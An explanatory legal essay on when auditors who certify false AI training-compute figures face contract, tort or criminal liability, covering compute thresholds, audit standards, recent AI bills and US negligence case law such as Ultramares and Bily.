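# Civil and criminal liability of auditors who certify false AI compute reports

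## What a compute report says and what its auditor certifies

If an auditor signs a false statement about how much computation went into an AI model, the developer that hired the auditor can sue, outsiders who relied on the signature sometimes can, and a prosecutor may bring charges if the auditor knew the figure was wrong. No court appears to have decided such a case, and current AI laws contain little about an auditor's own liability. Most of the answers come from older law that judges and legislatures made for financial auditors and for the surveyors and engineers who certify ships, buildings and products.

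In this field, compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A compute report is a developer's statement of that total, given to a regulator, an investor, a treaty partner or the public. A compute certificate is an outside auditor's signed statement that the report is correct within a stated margin.

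The total matters because several laws apply only above a compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and recent American laws and bills mostly set the threshold at 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out the usual case for such thresholds. Models generally become more capable, and potentially more dangerous, as compute grows. Compute is also measurable, a developer can know it early, and an outsider can check it. A high threshold spares small firms from rules written for large ones. But a developer near the threshold has a reason to count its compute narrowly, since a lower total can exempt it from the rules.

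### Estimating compute

One method starts from the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard formula:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the job achieves. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. If nobody has measured it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the person doing the count assume a default value or infer total compute from power consumption.

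The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware and starts from the model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020:

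compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the rule counts only those. It works well for the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It works less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores. Much of the compute at that stage goes into producing the attempts, and their number can't be inferred from the size of the original training data.

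Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of one Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. The developer multiplies these four numbers and reports 6.9×10^25 operations, but leaves out a further 75 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips at the same utilisation.

| Stage of training | Days | Operations | In the compute report? |
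|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 100 | 6.9×10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 75 | 5.2×10^25 | No |
| True total | 175 | 1.21×10^26 | |

In an example that later sections also use, a developer's true compute total is above a threshold of 10^26, but the developer reports a total well below it. An outside auditor, paid $2 million, certifies the lower figure.

The reported figure is 43% too low, yet every number in the developer's calculation is right. The chips, their speed, the utilisation and the 100 days are all as stated. The model-based method would even support the false figure: a model with 575 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes out at 6.9×10^25 as well. An auditor could repeat the arithmetic and cross-check it by the second method without finding anything wrong, because the error lies in what the developer chose to count. (Honest error in the inputs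 is a separate problem, which bears on fault. In this example utilisation would have to be 58% instead of 40% before the first run alone crossed the line.)

Whether leaving out reinforcement learning makes a report false depends on the counting rule. In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two published sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a draft from the European Commission. They argued that exclusions in both would let developers leave substantial work out of the count. Their best-known example concerns money. The widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 omits the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped train it. Their own rule would count all the compute the developer uses to produce the final system, except for free, openly available resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

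The developer in the example might be tempted to use that last exemption by describing its 75 days as safety training. Casper and colleagues would accept this only if the work did not also make the model more capable and the developer gave a justification that an auditor could check. For the same reason, they want the report to be itemised, with a description, a calculation and the reasons for any estimate or exemption given for each activity. A certificate for an itemised report would at least show which activities the auditor had looked at.

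### What an audit opinion promises

An audit opinion is a professional's conclusion, in a standard form of words, on whether someone else's statement meets stated criteria, and it does not guarantee that the statement is correct. For a compute report the criteria would be the counting rule, so an opinion that names no rule means very little. The auditor looks for errors that are material, meaning large or serious enough to change what a reasonable user of the report would decide. A fairly small error can be material if the true figure is near a threshold, while an error many times larger may not be material if the true figure is far from it.

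Auditors offer two levels of assurance. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, distinguishes them by how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor may accept. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive conclusion that, in its opinion, the report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and accepts more risk. Its conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe the report is wrong. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review.

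The gap between limited and reasonable assurance is wide in the example. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the engineers, recompute the 6.9×10^25 and compare it with the size of the model. These checks would reveal no problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to test whether the report is complete, by checking what the chips were doing on the days it does not mention. The cluster's job logs would show 20,000 chips busy for another 75 days, or 36 million chip-hours, compared with 48 million in the declared run. A competent auditor who read those logs could hardly miss the undeclared use. A developer that wants a low figure certified will prefer the cheaper engagement, and many readers of the certificate will not notice which level of assurance it provides.

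### What the law requires now

Illinois has gone furthest among American states towards outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count expressly includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning, with no exemption for safety work. Under this definition, the developer in the example has a covered model regardless of what it reported.

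From 1 January 2028, a "large frontier developer", meaning one with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, must hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require security measures, such as having the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The lead auditor signs the report "certifying the results of the audit", and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

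The auditor, however, certifies whether the developer has substantially complied with its safety duties, such as writing and following a frontier AI framework (a published plan for managing catastrophic risks) and publishing transparency reports. Those duties do not include reporting compute, and the Act does not require a compute figure in the transparency report or in the annual disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The civil penalties apply to developers. The Act creates no private right to sue but leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so an injured person who wanted to pursue an auditor would have to rely on ordinary law.

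The yearly audit applies only to developers above the threshold, so a developer whose false figure puts its only large model below the threshold has no statutory auditor to catch the error. An audit would be more likely to expose the error at a company that acknowledges one covered model but understates the compute of a second, because the auditor would have access to records and might ask why the framework did not cover the second model. As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues suggest letting a cost threshold trigger the rules independently of compute. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer escapes the audit if it fails either the revenue test or the compute test.

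The federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would use the 10^26 threshold, count reinforcement learning, as Illinois does, and set up two kinds of outside check.

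Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, on terms close to those in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and handling of risk are adequate, and report at least every six months.

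The IVO's lead partner would certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". This goes further than an ordinary audit opinion because, on its face, it is a statement of fact without the qualifier "in our opinion". The bill would also forbid an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but it would give licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The report need not include a compute figure, but if an IVO included one, the certification would presumably cover it.

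The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote that month. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts at binding safeguards as stalled at the end of the month. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

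In New York, bill A11636, which the Rules Committee introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July, would add third-party verifiers to the state's law on frontier developers. Each year a verifier would assess whether the developer had followed its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. It would also compare what the developer had told the public and officials about catastrophic risk with its own findings. This review comes closer than anything else in the three texts to checking a developer's statements, but it would cover a statement about compute only if that statement also concerned risk or compliance. Developers could choose their own verifiers until the end of 2028. From 2029 they could use only those with state accreditation. The bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee.

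No jurisdiction appears to require an outside auditor to certify a compute figure. The EU comes closest to requiring the figure itself. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record their training compute and to notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10^25 condition, but it does not require an auditor to certify the number. The developer in the example would gain nothing from its false report under these rules, since both totals are above 10^25. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order called for reports to the federal government on models above 10^26 operations, also without requiring certification, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For now, a compute certificate exists only where a developer chooses to buy one, perhaps to reassure investors or to show a regulator that a law does not apply.

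Proposals for real compute audits come mostly from people who work on chip exports and treaties. Avellar and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose audits of how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer. The company would collect job logs and billing records, apply the hardware formula and check the total against the chip-hours it had billed. It would send the results twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to an accredited auditor. If the developer in the example had rented its chips, this count would have covered all 175 days, because cloud companies bill for reinforcement learning like any other work. A customer could still evade the count by splitting its work among several providers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium.

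This plan needs a rule on cloud access and a profession of export auditors, but the agency did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, and no accreditation system for export auditors exists. The records may also be unreliable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment alleging that three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers.

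Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from the unused capacity instead. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors would verify the entries, some by re-running the work. The operator would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. In the example, that burden of proof would cover the 36 million hours missing from the report. Scher and Thiergart consider the verification difficult against a determined state, and most of the technical tools in their survey still need years of development.

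### Contract, tort and crime

An auditor that certifies a false figure could face three kinds of legal action. If the auditor did not do the work it promised the developer, the developer can sue for breach of contract and claim the resulting loss. A third party, meaning anyone other than the auditor and the developer, would usually sue in tort, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement, such as negligence or fraud. If the auditor committed a crime, the state can prosecute and punish it with a fine or prison. The prosecutor must normally prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the person suing only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

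## When a certified figure is false and when the auditor is at fault

In most lawsuits over a certificate, the person suing must show both that it was false in a way that mattered and that the auditor was at fault. Proving one does not prove the other, because a careful auditor may certify a false figure if the client forged its records, and a careless auditor may sign a figure that happens to be right.

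### How a compute figure can be wrong

Some error is unavoidable, and regulators can allow for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate compute by any method, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for instance when a developer has to estimate compute before training ends.

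The gap in the example is much larger than a 30% margin allows. The developer reported 6.9×10^25 operations, so the margin would extend to 9.0×10^25. The true total is 1.21×10^26, which is 75% above the reported figure (the gap is 43% of the true total). The margin is also meant for honest uncertainty, so it would not cover 75 more days of training that the developer knows about.

A precise figure can still break the counting rule. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute spent on private synthetic data they later discarded. Developers may leave out testing, exploratory research and the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If a law with a 10^26 threshold adopted this rule, the developer in the example could subtract any part of the 75 days spent on such work,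 but would have to subtract more than 30 days to fall below the threshold. The Illinois definition lists no exclusions and no margin.

Counting rules also conflict. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of its own larger one, the Commission's guidelines let it leave out the compute used to train the larger model, but the rule that Casper and colleagues propose would require it to count that compute. The same figure can therefore be right under one rule and false under the other. A developer that adopts a defensible reading of an unclear rule, and discloses it, has probably not made a false statement.

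The size of an error does not show whether anyone lied. The staff who wrote the compute report might have reused a template from before the company did any reinforcement learning, which would be an honest mistake. The figure would be just as wrong if a manager had told them to drop the 75 days to stay under the threshold, but then the company would have lied. Legislators can impose liability without requiring a lie. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk avoids a penalty only if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer could still face one.

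### Materiality near a threshold

Financial auditors often start by assuming that an error below 5% is immaterial. In 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies and auditors in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 not to rely on the percentage alone. A small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or affects whether the company meets a regulatory requirement.

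When a law applies only above a compute threshold, a small error can matter more to a regulator than a large one. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer reports 9.8×10^25 when the true total is 1.01×10^26. The error is only 3%, but it determines whether the regulator applies the law. If the developer instead reports 2×10^25 and the true total is 3×10^25, the regulator would do nothing differently. An investor might still care, because the developer needed 50% more compute than it had claimed.

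Near the threshold, an error can be material and still be too small to measure. With a 30% margin, any reported figure above about 7.7×10^25 is consistent with a true total above 10^26. An auditor in that range could certify the estimate with its margin, or measure utilisation directly to narrow the margin, but would have no good basis for certifying simply that the model is below the threshold. The 6.9×10^25 in the example is just outside this range, so an auditor who accepted the figure as reported would see no need for a warning.

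### Grades of fault

An auditor is negligent if it takes less care than a competent auditor would. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure of the same kind, though courts have never agreed on how much more serious. An auditor is reckless if it signs a statement despite knowing of a serious risk that the statement is false, or without caring whether it is true. It acts knowingly if it knows the statement is false, and innocently if it took proper care and believed what it signed.

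In the table below, the developer has hired the auditor for reasonable assurance. The reported figure stays the same from row to row, and so does the true figure.

| Grade of fault | What the auditor knew and checked |
|---|---|
| Innocent | It tested the job logs for the whole period. The developer had relabelled the 75 days as customer traffic, and nothing pointed to the change. |
| Negligent | It tested the logs for the declared 100 days but never asked what the chips did afterwards. |
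| Grossly negligent | It looked at no logs, copied the developer's spreadsheet and signed. |
| Reckless | An engineer mentioned a long reinforcement learning phase. The lead auditor realised that the total might be far too low, asked nothing more and signed. |
| Knowing | It read the logs, calculated 1.21×10^26 and certified 6.9×10^25 anyway. |

The auditor's degree of fault can depend on the type of engagement. An auditor hired for limited assurance might not be negligent for failing to test the later logs, since it never promised that much work. But it would still have to follow up the engineer's remark, because auditors must investigate signs of a material error even in a limited engagement.

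Gross negligence is harder to distinguish from recklessness, because negligence depends on the auditor's conduct and recklessness on its state of mind. English law distinguishes the two. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a person who honestly believes a false statement has not committed fraud, however poor the grounds for the belief. In American securities cases, many federal courts accept that an auditor was reckless if its work fell extremely far below ordinary care and the danger was so obvious that the auditor must have been aware of it. The auditor who copied the spreadsheet might therefore count as reckless in an American federal court but only as grossly negligent in an English one. Criminal charges usually require knowledge or something close to it.

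### When an opinion is false

An auditor can sincerely hold an opinion that turns out to be wrong. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors claimed the statement of belief had been false.

The Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it proves mistaken. It can lead to liability in three situations, which would apply to a compute certificate as follows:

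- The auditor does not believe the opinion. This covers the auditor who calculated 1.21×10^26 and certified the lower figure.
- The opinion contains a false statement of fact. An example would be "in our opinion, based on the job logs for the whole year" when the auditor had seen the logs for only 100 days.
- The auditor leaves out facts about its work that make the opinion misleading. A reader would assume that an auditor offering reasonable assurance had looked at some logs, so an auditor who had looked at none would need to disclose it.

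The Court set limits on the third situation. An opinion is not misleading just because the speaker knew a fact that pointed the other way, and an investor must identify the particular facts the speaker left out.

*Omnicare* was about a company's own statement in a document offering securities for sale, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to auditors' opinions. They may be stricter about an auditor's statement of how it did the work than about its opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York let investors in the insurer AmTrust pursue the audit firm BDO over its statement that it had followed auditing standards. A compute auditor that cites ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, would be making a similar statement.

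A certificate that uses the unqualified wording of the federal FRONTIER bill is false whenever the report is wrong, even if the auditor sincerely believed it. Sincerity is also no defence to a negligence claim, because the court asks how carefully the auditor formed its opinion.

### The standard of care without settled standards

To decide whether an auditor was negligent, a court normally hears evidence of what competent members of the profession do, but compute auditing hardly exists as a profession. Illinois requires its AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A judge looking for a standard might well start with this wording, even in a case about a compute certificate.

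In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. The requirements to plan the work, gather enough evidence, remain sceptical and keep records would carry over to compute audits. None of the standards explains how to count operations or test a job log. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, describes limitations in both of the usual methods of estimating compute and a need for standardised ones.

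There is also no professional body that could fill the gap. A column in The Korea Times (2026) notes that the Illinois Act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. A court could use such guidance as evidence of proper practice.

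*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed private proposal. It states that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for these audits exist yet, and it proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | Can it detect undisclosed training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
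| AAL-1 | A few weeks, relying mostly on what the company tells the auditor | $300,000–$600,000 | No |
| AAL-2 | Months, with interviews, internal documents and compute allocation records | $1 million or more | No |
| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access | Several million dollars a year | Major runs, if compute accounting is adequate |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Several million dollars a year | Yes, within the limits of the monitoring technology |

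The $2 million fee in the example would pay for an AAL-2 audit. An auditor accused of negligence might argue that audits at this level cannot be expected to find undisclosed training. The argument would work if the developer had hidden the 75 days, but it is much weaker if those days were in the compute allocation records that an AAL-2 auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for broad audits of safety and security, in which compute is one item among many. An auditor hired only to certify a compute total has less excuse for not reading the compute records.

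In January 2026 the same authors described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, so a court would be unlikely to demand either from an auditor working then. But courts can find that an industry's usual practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because radios were cheap and would have warned the crews of a storm. If early compute auditors all neglected to read job logs, a judge could reason the same way.

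### An auditor deceived by its client

The classic English case on deceived auditors is *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896). A mill manager overstated the stock of cotton and yarn for several years, so the company appeared profitable and paid dividends it could not afford. The auditors copied his figures without checking the stock, but the Court of Appeal cleared them. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", who may trust apparently honest staff but must investigate fully if something arouses suspicion.

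The auditors could have detected the fraud from the company's own books by adding purchases to the opening stock and subtracting sales. The court did not think their duty went that far. A compute auditor could do a similar calculation with chip-hours. In the example, the 36 million unexplained chip-hours would cost $72 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and few developers would leave so much computing time unused. Today an auditor who noticed the gap and accepted a vague answer would have a weak defence even under the 1896 rule.

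Courts and standard-setters have since expected more of auditors. In *Re Thomas Gerrard & Son* (1968), the High Court held auditors liable for not following up altered invoices, and noted that standards had become stricter since *Kingston*. International auditing standards now require financial auditors to consider the risk of fraud, including fraud by senior managers they have trusted for years. Yet the 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald cite, which alleges the use of replica servers, suggests that a client can fool even a sceptical auditor who visits the site.

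A recent case could have shown how an English court weighs a client's deception against an auditor's own failings. NMC Health, a hospital operator founded in the United Arab Emirates and listed in London, collapsed in 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt. Its administrators sued its auditor, EY, for £1.94 billion plus interest over the audits for 2012 to 2018 (The National, 2026). According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, they alleged that senior managers had in effect kept two sets of books and that EY should have noticed.

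EY argued that the managers had hidden the fraud from it. The National (2025) reported that NMC's side argued the audits "fell very far below the standards expected of a reasonably competent auditor". NMC's lawyers also told the court that the UK's accounting regulator had provisionally found "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in the 2018 audit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025).

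The trial ran from May to October 2025, but the judge never ruled. NMC dropped the claim on 29 January 2026 under a settlement in which EY admitted no liability. The amount, made public in May, was £105.5 million according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026), or about 5% of the sum claimed before interest. A settlement may reflect the cost and risk of litigation as much as the merits, so the low percentage is weak evidence that EY's defence would have succeeded.

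A smaller case did reach judgment that March. In *Wine Enterprise v Crowe*, the directors had signed a declaration showing £4.5 million in cash when the company had £6.50 in the bank. The High Court found that the auditor had breached its duties. But the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that even after such a finding, substantial damages can be hard to win when the losses result from the directors' own fraud.

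## Which outsiders may sue in the United States: Ultramares and after

An outsider who loses money because of a careless certificate must first show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them. The developer can rely on its contract with the auditor instead. American states disagree about which outsiders are owed this duty, and most of their rules go back to two New York opinions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo.

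### The bean weighers

In 1918 a New York firm sold Glanzer Brothers 905 bags of beans, priced by weight. The seller hired public weighers, told them who the buyer was and asked them to send the buyer a copy of their certificate. The weighers certified 228,380 pounds, and Glanzer Brothers paid for that weight. When the buyer tried to resell the beans, it found the shipment 11,854 pounds short, an error of about 5%. It sued the weighers for the $1,261.26 it had overpaid.

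The weighers had no contract with the buyers, but Cardozo (1922), in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, held them liable because they knew that the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction". A surgeon who sets a child's arm badly is liable to the child even though the father pays the bill, and Cardozo saw nothing new in applying the same principle to a certificate. However, a lawyer who certifies a title for a client without knowing who else will see the certificate owes strangers no duty.

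*Glanzer v. Shepard*, the bean-weighing case, is the closest old case to a false compute certificate. In both, a professional certifies a quantity for someone else's use, and the party paying the fee gains from an error in one direction. But the weighers weighed the bags themselves, while a compute auditor works from the developer's records. In the California case *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas also distinguished weighing beans from auditing. He wrote that anyone can check a weight against a uniform standard, while an audit opinion depends on judgement at every stage.

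A compute figure falls between the two. Someone has to choose a counting rule, and the auditor may have to estimate utilisation. But if the law fixes the rule and the job logs survive, a report that leaves out 75 days of training is much like a certificate that misstates the weight of a shipment of beans.

### Why negligence failed in Ultramares

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., which imported rubber on borrowed money, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them which lenders would see it. The balance sheet showed a net worth of $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger, and the accountants apparently never checked the entry against the invoices.

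Ultramares, a finance company, had hardly dealt with Stern before. It asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the 32 copies and began lending money to Stern. Stern went bankrupt a year later, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the accountants' negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent but set aside the award because the accountants owed a duty of care only to their client. He gave several reasons for this limit, and critics have objected to each.

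Cardozo's first concern in *Ultramares* was that if more outsiders could sue, one slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In the New Jersey case *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), Justice Sidney Schreiber thought this fear was exaggerated. Claimants would still have to prove that they relied on the audit and lost money as a result. Their own carelessness could reduce the award, and an auditor could sometimes state in the certificate who was entitled to rely on it. Auditors also seemed able to insure against the claims that federal law already allowed investors to bring. However, these limits reduce the number of claimants more than the amount at stake, and a few investors in one AI developer could lose billions.

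Cardozo also treated words differently from physical things. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) he had allowed an injured motorist to sue a carmaker without having a contract with it. In *Ultramares* he said that a defective car releases a physical force, while a certificate only puts a thought into circulation. Schreiber replied that New Jersey already let buyers recover purely financial losses from the makers of defective goods, and he saw no reason to treat a careless statement more leniently. Lucas distinguished auditors from manufacturers because a manufacturer controls the design of its product, while an auditor comments on figures that its client prepared. That is a fair defence of a compute auditor whose client forged the logs, but it does not help an auditor who never asked for the logs.

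The weighers had worked mainly to benefit the buyer, but Cardozo thought that Touche had worked mainly to benefit Stern and that lenders benefited only incidentally. Justice Joyce Kennard objected in her *Bily* dissent that most companies buy audits chiefly to convince outsiders. Her objection is even stronger for compute certificates, because a developer knows its own compute better than any auditor and has little use for a certificate except to show it to someone else.

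Accountants already owed a duty not to deceive anyone to whom they expected the client to show the certificate. Cardozo also argued that if they owed the same people a duty of care, the old distinction between fraud and negligence would almost disappear, and that only a legislature should make so large a change. But the two claims would still require different proof, and judges had themselves made the rule that limited negligence claims to the client. Legislatures did later act, and several sided with the accountants.

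Cardozo also feared that the duty would spread to lawyers who certify bonds and to companies that insure land titles. To some extent this has happened. Lucas cites a California decision that let a lender sue a borrower's lawyers over an opinion letter written to persuade it, and Schreiber cites a New Jersey ruling that notaries owe care to any member of the public who might reasonably rely on their certification. Both professions have survived, but a notary's mistake usually affects one deed, while a single compute certificate could influence a whole funding round.

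Finally, Cardozo doubted that a businessman who received a certificate free, as one of many possible investors, would expect more protection. Lucas added that a lender can commission its own audit, demand security for the loan or insist that the auditor deal with it directly. Wisconsin's supreme court had objected in 1983 that if lenders had to absorb the losses or hire their own accountants, credit would cost more for everyone. For compute, a large investor can make its own audit a condition of investing, but a rival developer or an ordinary citizen has no such bargaining power and no access to the data centre.

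### Why the fraud claim survived

The accountants had certified that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books and that, in their opinion, it gave a true picture of the company. The first statement was one of fact, and they had presented it as something they knew. Cardozo wrote that "fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none", so an honest belief in that statement was no defence if it was false.

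The accountants replied that they had tested a sample of about 200 invoices, but they did not say that it included any of the 17 invoices for the fictitious sales. Cardozo wrote that sampling may be enough to check regular entries, but it could not show whether this unusual entry reflected any real sales. He added that gross negligence is not itself fraud, but a jury may treat it as evidence that the auditor had no genuine belief in its own opinion. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

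Under this rule, a compute auditor that copied the developer's spreadsheet without looking at any logs could face fraud claims from strangers, because a jury could infer that the auditor had no real opinion to give.

### The tests that followed

New York kept the rule but restated it. Judge Matthew Jasen (1985), in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co*, set three conditions for a negligence claim by someone who had no contract with the accountant:

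- The accountant knew that the report would serve a particular purpose.
- A known party was meant to rely on it for that purpose.
- The accountant did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party would rely on the report.

The court decided two lenders' cases together. One lender alleged that Arthur Andersen knew the borrower was showing the lender its audited accounts, but the lender could point to no dealings with Andersen and lost. The other, European American Bank, had met and corresponded with the accountants throughout the loan about the value of the borrower's assets, and the court allowed its claim to proceed.

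The link is often the hardest condition to meet. Lucas notes that in *Security Pacific Business Credit Inc v Peat Marwick Main and Co* (1992), New York's highest court held that an unsolicited phone call from a lender to the auditor was not enough. Judge Hancock dissented, calling the rule "one of the most forbidding legal barriers in the country".

The same conditions protect engineers. In *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc., LLC* (Smith 2010), the buyers of a Manhattan apartment complained that it was too cold in winter and too hot in summer. They attributed contrary descriptions in the sales documents to the engineers. The claim failed because the engineers knew that buyers would read those documents but did not know of these particular buyers. A compute auditor in New York could therefore expect the same protection even if it was not an accountant.

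New Jersey took the opposite approach in *Rosenblum*. A family had sold its catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores in exchange for Giant's shares, allegedly relying on accounts that Touche Ross had audited. Giant had invented assets and hidden debts, and the shares became worthless. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose, unless the certificate limits who may see it. Courts in Wisconsin and Mississippi endorsed similar rules. Lucas found it arbitrary to limit the duty to people who get the accounts from the company, because an investor who gets the same report from a broker is just as foreseeable and the auditor controls neither route.

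The state's accountants lobbied against *Rosenblum*, and the New Jersey Legislature reversed it for them in *The Privity Law* (1995). An accountant there is now liable in negligence only to its client and to a claimant who meets conditions much like New York's. The client must have identified the claimant to the accountant in connection with a particular transaction, and the accountant must have shown the claimant, by words or conduct, that it understood the claimant would rely on its work. A bank needs the accountant's written acknowledgement. But the statute protects only certified public accountants and accounting firms, so an investor suing a specialist AI auditor in New Jersey could argue that the broad rule in *Rosenblum* still applies to that auditor.

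By 1992 most states had settled between these positions by following section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under subsection (2), a careless supplier of information is liable to a person, or a member of a limited group, if it means the information to guide them or knows that its client does. The loss must also arise from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one. Unlike in New York, the supplier need not know the claimant's name or have any contact with the claimant.

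Lucas describes the Restatement's illustrations. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor can be liable to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor agreed to the work on the express understanding that only one bank would see the report, it is not liable to others. An auditor is also not liable to a supplier who was going to sell the client goods on credit but bought control of the client instead. An auditor who gives a routine annual opinion for no stated purpose generally owes outsiders nothing, even if it knows that lenders use such opinions.

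California adopted this test in *Bily*. Osborne Computer was an early maker of portable computers, and Arthur Young had approved its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. An expert for the investors suing Arthur Young put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

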